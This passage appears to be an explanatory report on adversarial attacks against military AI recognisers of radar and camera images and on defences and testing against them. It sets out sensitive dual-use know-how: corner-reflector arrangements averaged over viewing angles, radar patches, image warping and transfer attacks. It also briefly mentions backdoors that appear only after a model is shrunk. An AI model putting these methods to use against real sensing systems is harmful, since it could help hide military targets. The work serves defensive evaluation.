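where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the sweep. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated a radar modelled on the one that recorded the MSTAR vehicle images. Its sweep of 591 megahertz gives a resolution of about 25 centimetres.

Detail along the flight path comes from the aircraft's movement. As the aircraft passes, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, and software combines thousands of echoes to work out where each one came from. The radar then performs as if it had a single antenna as long as the stretch it has flown. For a wavelength λ, a distance R and a stretch of length L, the resolution is

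λR / 2L

The simulated radar has a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. At 4,500 metres, it must fly about 230 metres, which takes just under five seconds, to resolve details 30 centimetres apart.

Bright areas in a greyscale radar image show strong echoes. Metal corners send the pulse straight back and appear as bright dots, while a smooth surface can deflect it and appear dark. Only the side of a vehicle that faces the radar returns much, and the ground behind it lies in shadow, so the same tank looks different from every direction. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues thought a trained analyst could tell the MSTAR vehicles apart but doubted that a layperson could. This need for training is one reason to use software for the task.

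Radar images give the attacker more freedom than photographs do. Changes to a photograph have to be faint because everyone knows what a truck looks like. Few people know what a truck looks like on radar, so one more bright dot among the others is not obviously wrong. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that bright spots usually indicate something man-made and that ordinary software can find them without AI. An odd cluster may lead the defender to send a camera or ask a person to look.

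### The MSTAR images and their limits

DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory recorded the MSTAR collection in the 1990s. The images show single vehicles, centred and cropped, from all sides. Researchers usually train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. *SAIPAS* and *SRAW-Attack* instead split the images into training and test sets at random. One set has 299 images of a T-62 tank, taken about 1.2 degrees apart around a full circle, so a randomly chosen test image probably has a nearly identical image in the training set.

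Classifiers get over 99% of these images right, but only partly by recognizing the vehicle. All the pictures of one type show the same vehicle on the same piece of ground, so *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) warns that a network can use the background to identify the type. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites a network trained on background alone that scored over 40%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten types. It also cites a test in which swapping the backgrounds of the test images reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

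The 2020 survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* adds that researchers know the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them. The cropping also makes the task easier. When RAND trained a detector to find the same vehicles in larger scenes, the detector reached an mAP of only 0.57.

These faults also affect attack results. An attack that disturbs the grass around a tank will fool a classifier that relies on the grass, but it might fail on one that relies on the tank itself.

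### Changing the finished image

The earliest attacks on radar classifiers were the standard ones for photographs, such as FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and they worked very well. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) used PGD to attack a classifier that was 90% accurate on a sample of MSTAR images. Its accuracy fell to 44% with a budget of 0.001, to 7% with 0.002 and to zero with 0.005. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is only slightly more than one of 255 brightness steps.

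Such changes can also carry over to other networks. *MAS-PD*, a transfer attack tested on MSTAR, had an average success rate of about 69% on vision transformers and 67% on convolutional networks. Older methods reached at most 50% and under 40%, respectively. However, the substitute and target networks were trained on the same dataset, which usually makes transfer easier.

*SRAW-Attack*, from January 2026, warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it. The attack divides the image into a three-by-three grid, with the vehicle in the middle cell and background in the other eight. It then uses gradients from the classifier to choose a shift for each cell's centre point, and stretches the image smoothly to fit. The middle point may move only slightly, but the outer points can move further because the researchers found that networks relied more on the background than on the vehicle.

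When the attacker had full knowledge of each network, *SRAW-Attack* fooled eight classifiers 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.1% for the next best method. The lead was larger against a network trained to resist PGD, where *SRAW-Attack*, which warps the image, succeeded 63.0% of the time and the next best method 50.4%. That training had prepared the network for altered pixel values but not for warping. The attack was designed to exploit MSTAR's repeated backgrounds, which probably explains some of its success.

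The warped images also scored best on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. LPIPS was developed for ordinary photographs, so the score doesn't show what a radar analyst would notice.

All these attacks need access to the radar system's own images, and *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) considers such access "hardly feasible" in practice. *SRAW-Attack* acknowledges that producing its warp physically "remains challenging" and suggests deceptive jamming as a possible route.

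### Adding objects to the simulation

A more practical attacker would put something on the ground that sends back an extra echo. At the frequencies these radars use, the echo from a vehicle is close to the sum of the echoes from a limited number of points and edges, called scattering centres:

E = E_1 + E_2 + … + E_N

Each term in the scattering model depends on a few physical properties of a scatterer, the part that reflects the pulse, such as its position, strength and length. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, added terms and searched for values of these properties that would mislead a classifier. A pixel attack on a 10,000-pixel image can choose 10,000 values independently, whereas this attack chooses at most seven for each added scatterer. It still fooled eight networks 53.7% of the time on average with one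 scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. In one case, a network labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with 97% confidence.

Training a classifier on pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against scatterer attacks, so a good result against one kind of attack is weak evidence of a good result against the other.

The scatterers satisfied the equations for radar echoes, but this didn't guarantee that they could be built. Peng and colleagues let the search start in the vehicle's radar shadow as well as on the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues object that no pulse reaches the shadow, so a real object there would return no echo. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) introduced an attack that places the scatterers on the target itself. In the tests by Brignac and colleagues, three such scatterers cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 31%, making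 them nearly as effective as three of the earlier kind, which cut it to 28%.

In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024) call the attacks of this period only "pseudo-physical". Researchers had calculated an echo and added it to a finished image, without passing the echo through the steps a radar uses to form an image.

Another approach is to transmit a false signal. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, computed a patch that darkens parts of a ship instead of adding bright spots. When the attacker had full knowledge of a YOLOv5 detector, the patch cut the detector's mAP from 0.98 to 0.37 on 100 test images. The share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from one in about 23 images to one per image. The patch also reduced the performance of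 other YOLO models that the attacker had not used to compute it. The best of the other patches tested left the mAP at 0.64, but the researchers placed those patches at random and their own according to the ships' known positions, so the comparison is not fair.

They tested the patch only on image files and imagine a jammer that would produce the same effect. To darken a ship, the jamming signal would have to cancel part of the real echo, which requires precise timing. Zhang and colleagues at RAND note that transmitter-based methods need very accurate tracking of the radar. They also doubt that an attacker who could do this would use a pattern that fools only AI, since the same equipment could also hide the object from human analysts.

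### Viewing angle as something the attacker must know

Lemeire and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which need no power and cost little. Each has three metal plates at right angles, which bounce an incoming radar pulse back the way it came. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, about the same as a metal sphere 25 metres across.

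Earlier scatterer attacks assumed that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption and searched for an arrangement that works on average over many directions. If S is the scene, R the added reflectors, a_n one of N viewing angles and O the process that turns a scene into an image, the attacker looks for the R that maximises

(1/N) Σ_n L( f( O(S, a_n) + O(R, a_n) ), y )

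This is the same idea as averaging over views when designing a printed patch. The vehicle images came from MSTAR, and the simulation passed the reflectors' echoes through each step of image formation before adding them to the images. The attacker knew the radar's technical details and the classifier, a convolutional network called AConvNet. Lemeire and colleagues averaged the fooling rate over the ten vehicle types and counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

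| What the attacker knew about the viewing angle | Reflectors | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 40.7% |
| Nothing | 4 | 69.1% |
| Nothing | 8 | 82.2% |
| Nothing; reflectors placed at random | 4 | 7.4% |
| To within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3% |
| Exactly | 1 | up to 99.2% |

A single reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so covering every direction takes at least four. The random and computed arrangements both covered every direction, so extra bright spots alone do not explain the 69.1%.

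With one reflector, uncertainty of up to 45 degrees cut the fooling rate by about half, to 47.3%. The drop was this large partly because of the test design. The researchers computed each of these attacks from a single image taken at the expected angle. They scored the attacker with exact knowledge on that same image, and the less certain attacker on every image within the 45 degrees. An attacker who used several images from that range would probably have done better.

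An attacker can sometimes predict the radar's viewing angle. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, and the crew of a parked truck knows which way the truck is facing, so the crew could work out roughly the angle from which the satellite will next image it. The angle is harder to predict when the radar is on a drone, which can approach from any side, or when the truck is moving, because the angle changes at every bend.

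In this simulation, the attack could work just as well without access to the target model. Reflectors computed for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Reflectors computed for the other networks were less effective against new targets, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest target throughout. A poor estimate of the angle, however, substantially reduced the attack's success.

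The comparison favours the attacker who lacks the model, because all five networks were convolutional and had learned the same ten labels from the same collection. It also covers only one fact about the sensor. The attacker always knew the radar's frequency, resolution and method of forming images, and Lemeire and colleagues did not test what happens when the attacker has these wrong. They say that, in practice, the attacker needs accurate estimates of the radar's specifications.

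Even the attack on a known model doesn't require full knowledge of it, because the search uses the classifier's scores for trial arrangements and no gradients. Someone with a captured classifier that returned scores could therefore run the search without extracting the weights, although it tested 2,400 arrangements for each vehicle type, each on dozens of images. The attacker would also need radar images of the vehicle from many angles. With images only every 90 degrees, the fooling rate fell to 37.0%.

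### RAND's reflectors and the retrained detector

RAND's simulation used a much simpler attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the RetinaNet detector they had trained on larger scenes. They added the calculated echo of a single foot-wide reflector to each vehicle in the test images, without using the detector to choose its position. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.57 to 0.32. When they scattered the reflectors at random over the scene, the mAP stayed at 0.57.

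The random reflectors that produced the 7.4% in the SAIPAS test could also land anywhere in the scene, and RAND found that such reflectors have no effect. A fairer control would put them on the vehicle without consulting the classifier. Lemeire and colleagues do not report one, so part of the gap between 7.4% and 69.1% may come from putting the reflectors in a sensible place, which takes no knowledge of the model.

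RAND then retrained the detector on images with a reflector on each vehicle, and the mAP recovered to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reflectors are a poor tactic, because they draw attention and the defender can train the software to detect vehicles despite them. However, the reflector was in the same place on every vehicle, and neither study tested an attacker who computes a new arrangement against the retrained detector. RAND also did not test larger reflectors, which it expected could hide a scene completely.

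### No demonstration against a real radar

Lemeire and colleagues found no physical demonstration of this kind of attack against a SAR system. A revision of their paper from about October 2026 repeats this finding, and no such demonstration appears to have been published by early December. Some papers' titles wrongly suggest one. *SAR-PATT* (2025) describes its attack as physical and reports fooling rates of up to 97.87%, but its "physical world" is fully simulated.

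The closest real experiments each fall short of a physical adversarial attack on a SAR image recogniser. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, report the first physical attack on detectors that turn drones' radio signals into images, but those detectors do not use SAR. *Time modulated metasurface assisted moving target jamming* describes experiments in which an electronically controlled surface created false moving targets for a SAR system. This is conventional radar deception and does not use a pattern computed against a trained recogniser.

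RAND's patches were less effective in the desert than on image files, and disturbed the detectors only up to a height of about 100 feet. Reflectors may also do worse in the field than their high simulated rates suggest. The gap between simulation and field may be smaller for them, because a corner reflector is a simple object and the equations that Lemeire and colleagues used for its echo agree closely with measurements. Its behavior on a vehicle is uncertain. Their simulation leaves out pulses that bounce between the reflector and the hull. It also leaves out the hull blocking the radar's view of a reflector, which probably makes the all-round coverage look better than it would be. Finally, it assumes that the crew can position every reflector exactly, but some of the computed positions might block a hatch or a sight, and the crew might have to realign the reflectors each time the vehicle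 moved.

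## Defences and what each one takes from the attacker

A defender can try to limit an attacker who has paint, reflectors or access to the video feed in several ways. Keeping the model secret denies the attacker knowledge of it, and robust training makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the image. If the system combines several views of a target, the attacker has to succeed more than once. Quick retraining shortens the time for which a successful attack keeps working. Attackers can counter each of these defences, so a defence's results mean little until it has been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

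### Secrecy

Hiding the model did little in RAND's graded test. The classifier was 18% accurate against the least informed attacker and 8% accurate against the best informed, and Zhang and colleagues consider either figure low enough to disrupt operations. They still advise the Pentagon to protect the weights and training data first, because with each fact an opponent lacks, it must spend more on collecting images and building a substitute model. They add in a note that the Pentagon should weigh this benefit against the cost of secrecy.

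Secrecy helps more when attacks transfer poorly between models, as in the Norwegian frigate study. Patches may also transfer poorly. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches on networks that label every pixel of a road scene. A patch computed for one network cut that network's score from 0.90 to 0.79, but it harmed the other networks hardly more than a random patch did.

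Training images are easier to keep secret than a model's architecture or weights. *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kalin, Noever and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that identified a model's architecture with over 95% confidence by probing it. The weights are stored on every drone that runs the model, but the training images can stay in a guarded building. An attacker who has none of these can still try a transfer attack, which also avoids query monitoring.

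### Reserve models and shuffled pixels

If an opponent steals the weights, the defender can switch to a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea that they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one. If there is credible evidence of theft, the defender discards that model and deploys another, so the opponent's white-box attack becomes a transfer attack.

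The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept only 10–12% accuracy under RAND's black-box transfer attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. If the chance that an opponent has the weights is p, the single model averages 18 − 10p per cent accuracy under attack. The reserves average about 11% if the defender replaces a stolen model at once, so they do better only if p is above about 70%. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that reserves may be advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely.

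Even the 10–12% figure may be too high, because it comes from an attacker who built their own substitute model. An opponent who stole the first model could use that as the substitute, or combine it with others. Splitting the data may also be unnecessary. In the graded test, a model kept 10% accuracy against an attacker who knew its architecture and training data but not its weights. If both networks were trained on all the data, the second might therefore do about as well after a theft as it would with split data, and the first would be stronger before one.

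Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the pixels of every image in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model itself. In the linear example, shuffling assigns each weight to a different pixel, so a substitute trained on ordinary images would match the signs of the target's weights only about half the time, no better than guessing.

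Shuffling reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%, because convolutional networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels and shuffling breaks these up. The study often writes "percent" for percentage points, so accuracy probably fell from 73% to about 53%. The defence also depends on keeping the pixel arrangement secret, and replacing the arrangement is awkward because the network has to be trained on each new one. Anyone who obtains the preprocessing code can include the shuffle when computing the gradient, and a query attack doesn't need the code. RAND left both of these adapted attacks to future work.

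### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training aims to protect a model even when the attacker knows everything about it. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ), taken over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is an attack that seeks, for each training image x with label y, the change δ within the budget ε that raises the loss L the most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

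The results have improved. A CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues' original method kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* keeps 75.3%, and labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly. On ImageNet, the best model scores 62.1% under attack at the smaller budget of 4/255, and 78.8% unattacked.

Training a classifier to resist attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models in *VanillaBench* were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. A commander who used a robust model would have to accept this loss on every image, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

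Training methods that skip the long inner attack are faster, but they can fail without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studied several of these methods, and even the best one's robustness suddenly collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network kept 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

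The paper *ARMOR* applied adversarial training to three networks, using radar images of vehicles from MSTAR and of ships from FUSAR-Ship. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and used 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | MSTAR, unaltered | MSTAR, attacked | FUSAR-Ship, unaltered | FUSAR-Ship, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
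| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

The MSTAR figures are high for such a large budget, although a fuller set of attacks such as AutoAttack might lower them. The ship classifiers were trained on only 500 images of five ship types and were wrong about half the time even without an attack. *ARMOR* attributes this to the difficulty of the ship images, including very uneven numbers of each type. It gives no results for normally trained networks, so the share of the errors due to adversarial training is unknown.

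An attacker who knows that a model has had this training can use a kind of change that the training left out, such as the warping and added scatterers that fooled radar classifiers trained on pixel attacks. The attacker can also change a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) changed between 5 and 20 pixels in CIFAR-10 images, mostly against robust models. Its attack fooled the models on 455 images where an earlier method had failed, but failed on 263 where the earlier method had worked, so testing with either method alone would overstate the models' robustness.

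### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, where adversarial training offers only test results. The software adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and reports the most common label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the ordinary classifier, η is the noise and σ is its strength. A small change to x hardly alters the range of noisy copies, so it cannot shift the vote by much. Suppose the top label has probability p_A and the next has p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the reported label stays the same for every change whose L2 norm is below

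R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

But the guaranteed range is small. If σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "frigate" and 1% "cruise ship", R is 0.58. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that is about 1.5 brightness steps per pixel, far less than the usual eight. The patch in the earlier linear example, which changed 200 pixels by 0.5 each, has an L2 norm of 7.1. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can make a change larger than R.

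*LipNeXt* (2026) raises two further objections. The software estimates the probabilities from a sample, so it sometimes certifies an image wrongly, typically in under 0.1% of cases. It also needs thousands or tens of thousands of classifications per image. At 10,000 copies per frame and 30 frames per second, that is 300,000 classifications every second. *LipNeXt* instead strictly limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the image changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling. Other researchers still add noise but clean each copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved on the best results for this method, but the guarantee still covers only changes with a small L2 norm.

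Brignac and colleagues compared their own defence with ordinary smoothing on MSTAR radar images. In their defence, a generative model takes the possibly attacked image and produces ten pictures of the vehicle as it might appear on radar from other angles. The classifier labels each picture, and a majority vote determines the final label. The table gives the accuracy of each defence.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, budget 0.001 | PGD, budget 0.005 | Three scatterers on the vehicle |
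|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.002 | 99% | 60% | 0% | 28% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 20% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Vote over ten generated views | 95% | 95% | 94% | 86% |

Weak noise did not stop the stronger attacks, and noise strong enough to weaken them left the classifier with 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten vehicles. The test may understate how well smoothing works, because Brignac and colleagues describe adding the noise to a pretrained classifier, while developers who use smoothing usually train the classifier on noisy images first.

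The generated views did far better, but only against attacks computed on the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the defence would compute the change through the generative model as well, averaging over many random views. Researchers have used this method to break other defences that rely on randomness or long chains of processing. Brignac and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work, so nobody yet knows how much of the 94% would remain under it.

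### Why a pixel budget does not cover patches or paint

A classifier that resists faint changes across the whole image may not resist a patch, and training it against faint changes could in some cases make patches more effective.

In the linear example, the worst faint change lowered the score by 6.27, more than enough to overcome its lead of 2. Suppose robust training produces a classifier with the same lead that relies on only 250 pixels, each with a weight of 0.2. The absolute weights now add up to 50 instead of 200, so the worst faint change lowers the score by only 1.57, which is not enough to change the label. But a patch that changes each pixel by 0.5 now lowers the score by 0.1 per pixel, so it needs to cover just over 20 of the important pixels, compared with about 200 for the original classifier.

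Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found a similar gap in real networks. They simulated patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of a face image, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. The best adversarially trained face recogniser had under 40% accuracy against strong versions of this attack. Its accuracy on unaltered faces was below 70%, about 20 points lower than the original model's. With randomised smoothing, accuracy was under 20% even against fairly weak versions of the attack.

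The results for stickers on stop signs were somewhat better. Adversarially trained models kept less than 50% accuracy against the stronger attacks, and models that used smoothing kept slightly over 60%. The same models did much better against the faint changes they were trained to resist, so the training had worked, but for a different kind of attack.

Wu and colleagues proposed training on a more suitable simulated attack, in which the attacker may place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern. Models trained this way resisted the spectacles and stickers much better. But the defender has to choose the rectangle's size in advance, and a truck painted all over falls well outside the range of attacks used in training.

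A second 2026 paper, *ARMOR*, by Haoran Wang, Matthew Lau and colleagues, tested defences against patches on car roofs in overhead images. It used only 780 training images from a camera above a side street, which is closer to what a military developer would have than CIFAR-10's 60,000. With so little data, adversarial training was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

Their own method uses random patches instead of computed ones. During training, it blacks out the background and places a patch of random pixels on each car, so the detector learns to rely on the rest of the car. The table shows a YOLOv3 detector's average confidence that a car was present. Detectors usually report an object when this figure is above 0.50.

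| Training | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed against the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on local images | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Black backgrounds and random patches | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Randomised smoothing, image compression and a filter that tries to find and mask patches scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against the stronger patches. In one example with two patched cars, the filter found and masked only one patch, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch.

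The researchers then varied the attack on their own detector and lowered its confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, so an attacker with full knowledge could still, on average, keep cars from being reported. The defence worked better against printed patches computed on the original detector, where confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training. However, it lowered confidence in unpatched cars when the images were blurred by motion, to 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training.

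The defender can also lower the detection threshold. After ordinary training, the strongest patch cut the detector's confidence to 0.14 but left its average precision at 0.95. The patched cars must therefore still have scored higher than almost everything else in the scene, so a lower threshold would have found most of them. Lowering the threshold is easier for a fixed camera above one street than for a drone over unfamiliar ground, where it could produce many false alarms.

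### Making the attacker succeed several times

A patch often works at only one apparent size. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest enlarging and shrinking each image, running a separate model for each scale and combining the results. If this takes too much computing power, they recommend one model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which would force the attacker to make a much larger patch. They did not test either idea. An attacker who expected several scales would average over all of them when computing the patch, which is harder than attacking one scale but may still be possible.

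Video also gives the defender repeated chances to detect a target; RAND estimated one detection every 3.3 seconds. Combining different types of sensor should help more, because paint that fools a camera has no effect on radar. How much it helps depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time.

Suppose an attacker can hide a truck from each of three sensors 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss the truck in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause, such as a roof over the truck, defeats all three together. For each sensor's total to stay at 20%, it must fail independently in 11.1% of the remaining cases. All three then miss the truck in

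0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ = 10.1%

of cases, nearly 13 times as often as before, although no single sensor has become worse. The table compares a system that reports a truck if any sensor detects it with one that requires two sensors to agree.

| Share of cases in which one cause defeats all three | Truck missed, any sensor is enough | Truck missed, two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
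| 5% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

Accepting a detection from any one sensor is the best rule against hiding, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of three sensors independently raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, the system raises one in about 14% of them, compared with 0.7% if two sensors must agree. An attacker who knows the rule can choose decoys against the first or concealment against the second.

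Experiments on whether attacks carry over between kinds of image give mixed results. Kalin and colleagues trained separate classifiers on overhead vehicle images in visible light, infrared, greyscale and each of the three colours, and tried digital attacks built for one kind of image on the others. The infrared classifier resisted simple one-step attacks built for the other kinds, but the researchers left the other four of their six attack types, including three forms of PGD, for future work. In the TNO vehicle experiment, a pattern computed on visible video reduced detection in infrared by at most 7%. Neither study tested a system that combines the sensors. Someone who controlled both video feeds could attack each with its own pattern.

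Zhang and colleagues use a road accident to show why voting can fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser sensor, and two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also reclassified the object at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it deleted the record of the object's movement, leaving too little data to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

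Zhang and colleagues recommend that military software keep one continuous record for each object and match new detections to it even when the label changes. An attack that only alters the label would then leave the record intact. To defeat such a system, an attacker has to hide the object from every sensor long enough for the software to lose it, or create false objects that confuse the matching.

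### What human review can catch

In RAND's scenario, the software searches far more material than people could, and analysts check what it finds. These checks catch false alarms and wrong labels but not objects the software misses, so analysts also have to see some of the images in which it found nothing, chosen at random or because the sensors disagree.

Suppose analysts check 2% of these images at random and recognise every truck they see. If the software misses a truck in 50 images, the analysts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding it. If the software misses it in only five, the chance is about 10%. Such checks can therefore expose an attack that an opponent uses repeatedly, but will often miss one that succeeds only once.

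An opponent can also overload the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys could waste analysts' time until the defender has to ignore the AI system. They add that using many decoys would give the defender examples for retraining. If a drone selects a target without a link to its pilot, human review has to happen before launch or after the strike.

### Retraining and the speed of response

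Once the defender has examples of an attack, retraining can make the model resist it, as RAND's retrained radar detector did. Zhang and colleagues consider this so easy that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. The difficulty is in the discovery, particularly when the attack hides objects. They estimate how long each stage takes:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
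| Developing a software patch, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Installing new software | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

They compare this with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept developing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. They conclude that it mattered how quickly each side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement. On this view, the Pentagon can use a recogniser that it knows an opponent will sometimes fool, provided it notices quickly when this happens.

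Suppose truck crews change their paint every 30 days. If the defender takes 20 days to notice each new design and 10 to retrain the model, the update arrives just as the crews repaint. If regular checks let the defender notice in two days, the updated model works for 18 of the 30 days. Faster software installation would make little difference, because that stage takes only hours.

A stolen copy of a model can still help an attacker after the defender retrains the original. In the tests on car roofs, a patch computed on the detector before it was retrained still cut its confidence from 0.96 to 0.36 after ordinary training on local images. Training with black backgrounds and random patches changed the detector more, and attackers then did better by starting from a random pattern than from the old patch. A defender who retrains after a theft should therefore test the new model against attacks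 computed on the old model and on the new one.

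## Testing a recogniser before it is fielded

A model that resists one attack may fail against another, so testers have to decide which attacker to imitate before they measure anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the opponent would want to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the software's output and what resources that would take. The defender should also work out how it could respond and with what resources, which together with the earlier answers gives most of a threat model.

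### From the mission to the test

The harm an error does depends on the mission. Software that picks targets may need high precision, even if that lowers recall, while surveillance software may need high recall, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a committee's advice to the US Air Force.

Suppose a drone's camera passes 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military trucks. With a low reporting threshold, the software reports 95 of the trucks and 60 civilian vehicles, so its recall is 95% and its precision 61%. With a high threshold, it reports 70 trucks and 2 civilian vehicles, for a recall of 70% and a precision of 97%. The low threshold could work if analysts check every report, but a drone that strikes without human approval needs the high one. Its testers should also measure separately how often an attack makes the software mistake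 a civilian vehicle for a target, because missed trucks could easily account for most of an overall error rate and obscure these mistakes.

Testers who play the attacker can have different amounts of information, and four levels of information cover many of the situations a fielded recogniser could face.

| What the testers receive | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|
| Weights, preprocessing code and a description of every defence | The opponent has copied the software from captured hardware |
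| Training images and the list of labels | The developers used a public collection, or someone leaked theirs |
| A sealed device that returns answers | The opponent has captured a drone but cannot decrypt the weights |
| Public information about the mission | The opponent has captured and stolen nothing |

If one team runs all the tests, it should start with those that give it the least information, because it can't forget the model's weights once it has seen them. According to the HEART library's documentation, even white-box attacks can fail, so if the team gets weaker results with the weights than without them, that suggests the white-box attack is faulty.

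If the recogniser has a defence, the best-informed testers should design attacks to defeat it, for instance by computing a patch that works at every scale the software checks. They should also run attacks that ignore the defence. If the tailored attacks succeed much more often, the defence works mainly against opponents who don't know about it.

Testers also need the version of the model that will be fielded. Smith and Ingram explain that developers often shrink a network to fit a small onboard computer, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. This can slightly reduce accuracy. Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant behaviour that appears only after the network is shrunk, which tests on the full-size network would miss.

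Digital and physical attacks need separate tests because a pattern that works in the image file may do little once a camera has filmed it, as RAND's drone flights showed. Digital tests can be run on thousands of images to find out whether a harmful pattern exists. Physical tests are needed to find out whether it survives the camera, but each trial may take a flight. If an attack fails in ten independent flights, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, by the calculation applied earlier to the die-cast vehicles. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 flights without a success, varied enough in height, angle and light to count as independent.

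Testers should report each score under attack beside the score for the same images without the attack, at the same threshold, because a defence that raises one can lower the other.

### What HEART measures

The HEART software prints both scores together. In the beginner's guide, HEART's developers also try an attack that draws a simulated laser beam across each of the ten overhead images, which are from a collection published by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The attack lowers the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 50%. The software also reports the average size of the change as an L2 norm of 28.5. Spread evenly over an image, a change of that size would shift every pixel value by about 19 brightness steps, more than twice the usual limit of eight.

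With so few images, a measured accuracy of 50% could mean a true accuracy from about 20% to 80%. This sample is large enough for a tutorial, but a real evaluation would need hundreds or thousands of images. The laser beam also exists only in the image file, so this is a digital test of an attack that someone might later try physically.

The guide adds that an attack aimed at a chosen label can sometimes finish sooner than one that accepts any error, because its goal is better defined. Testers should therefore run both. If only the attack aimed at a chosen label succeeds, the model is still vulnerable to both, and the other attack failed because its search was poor.

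### Combining the results into one figure

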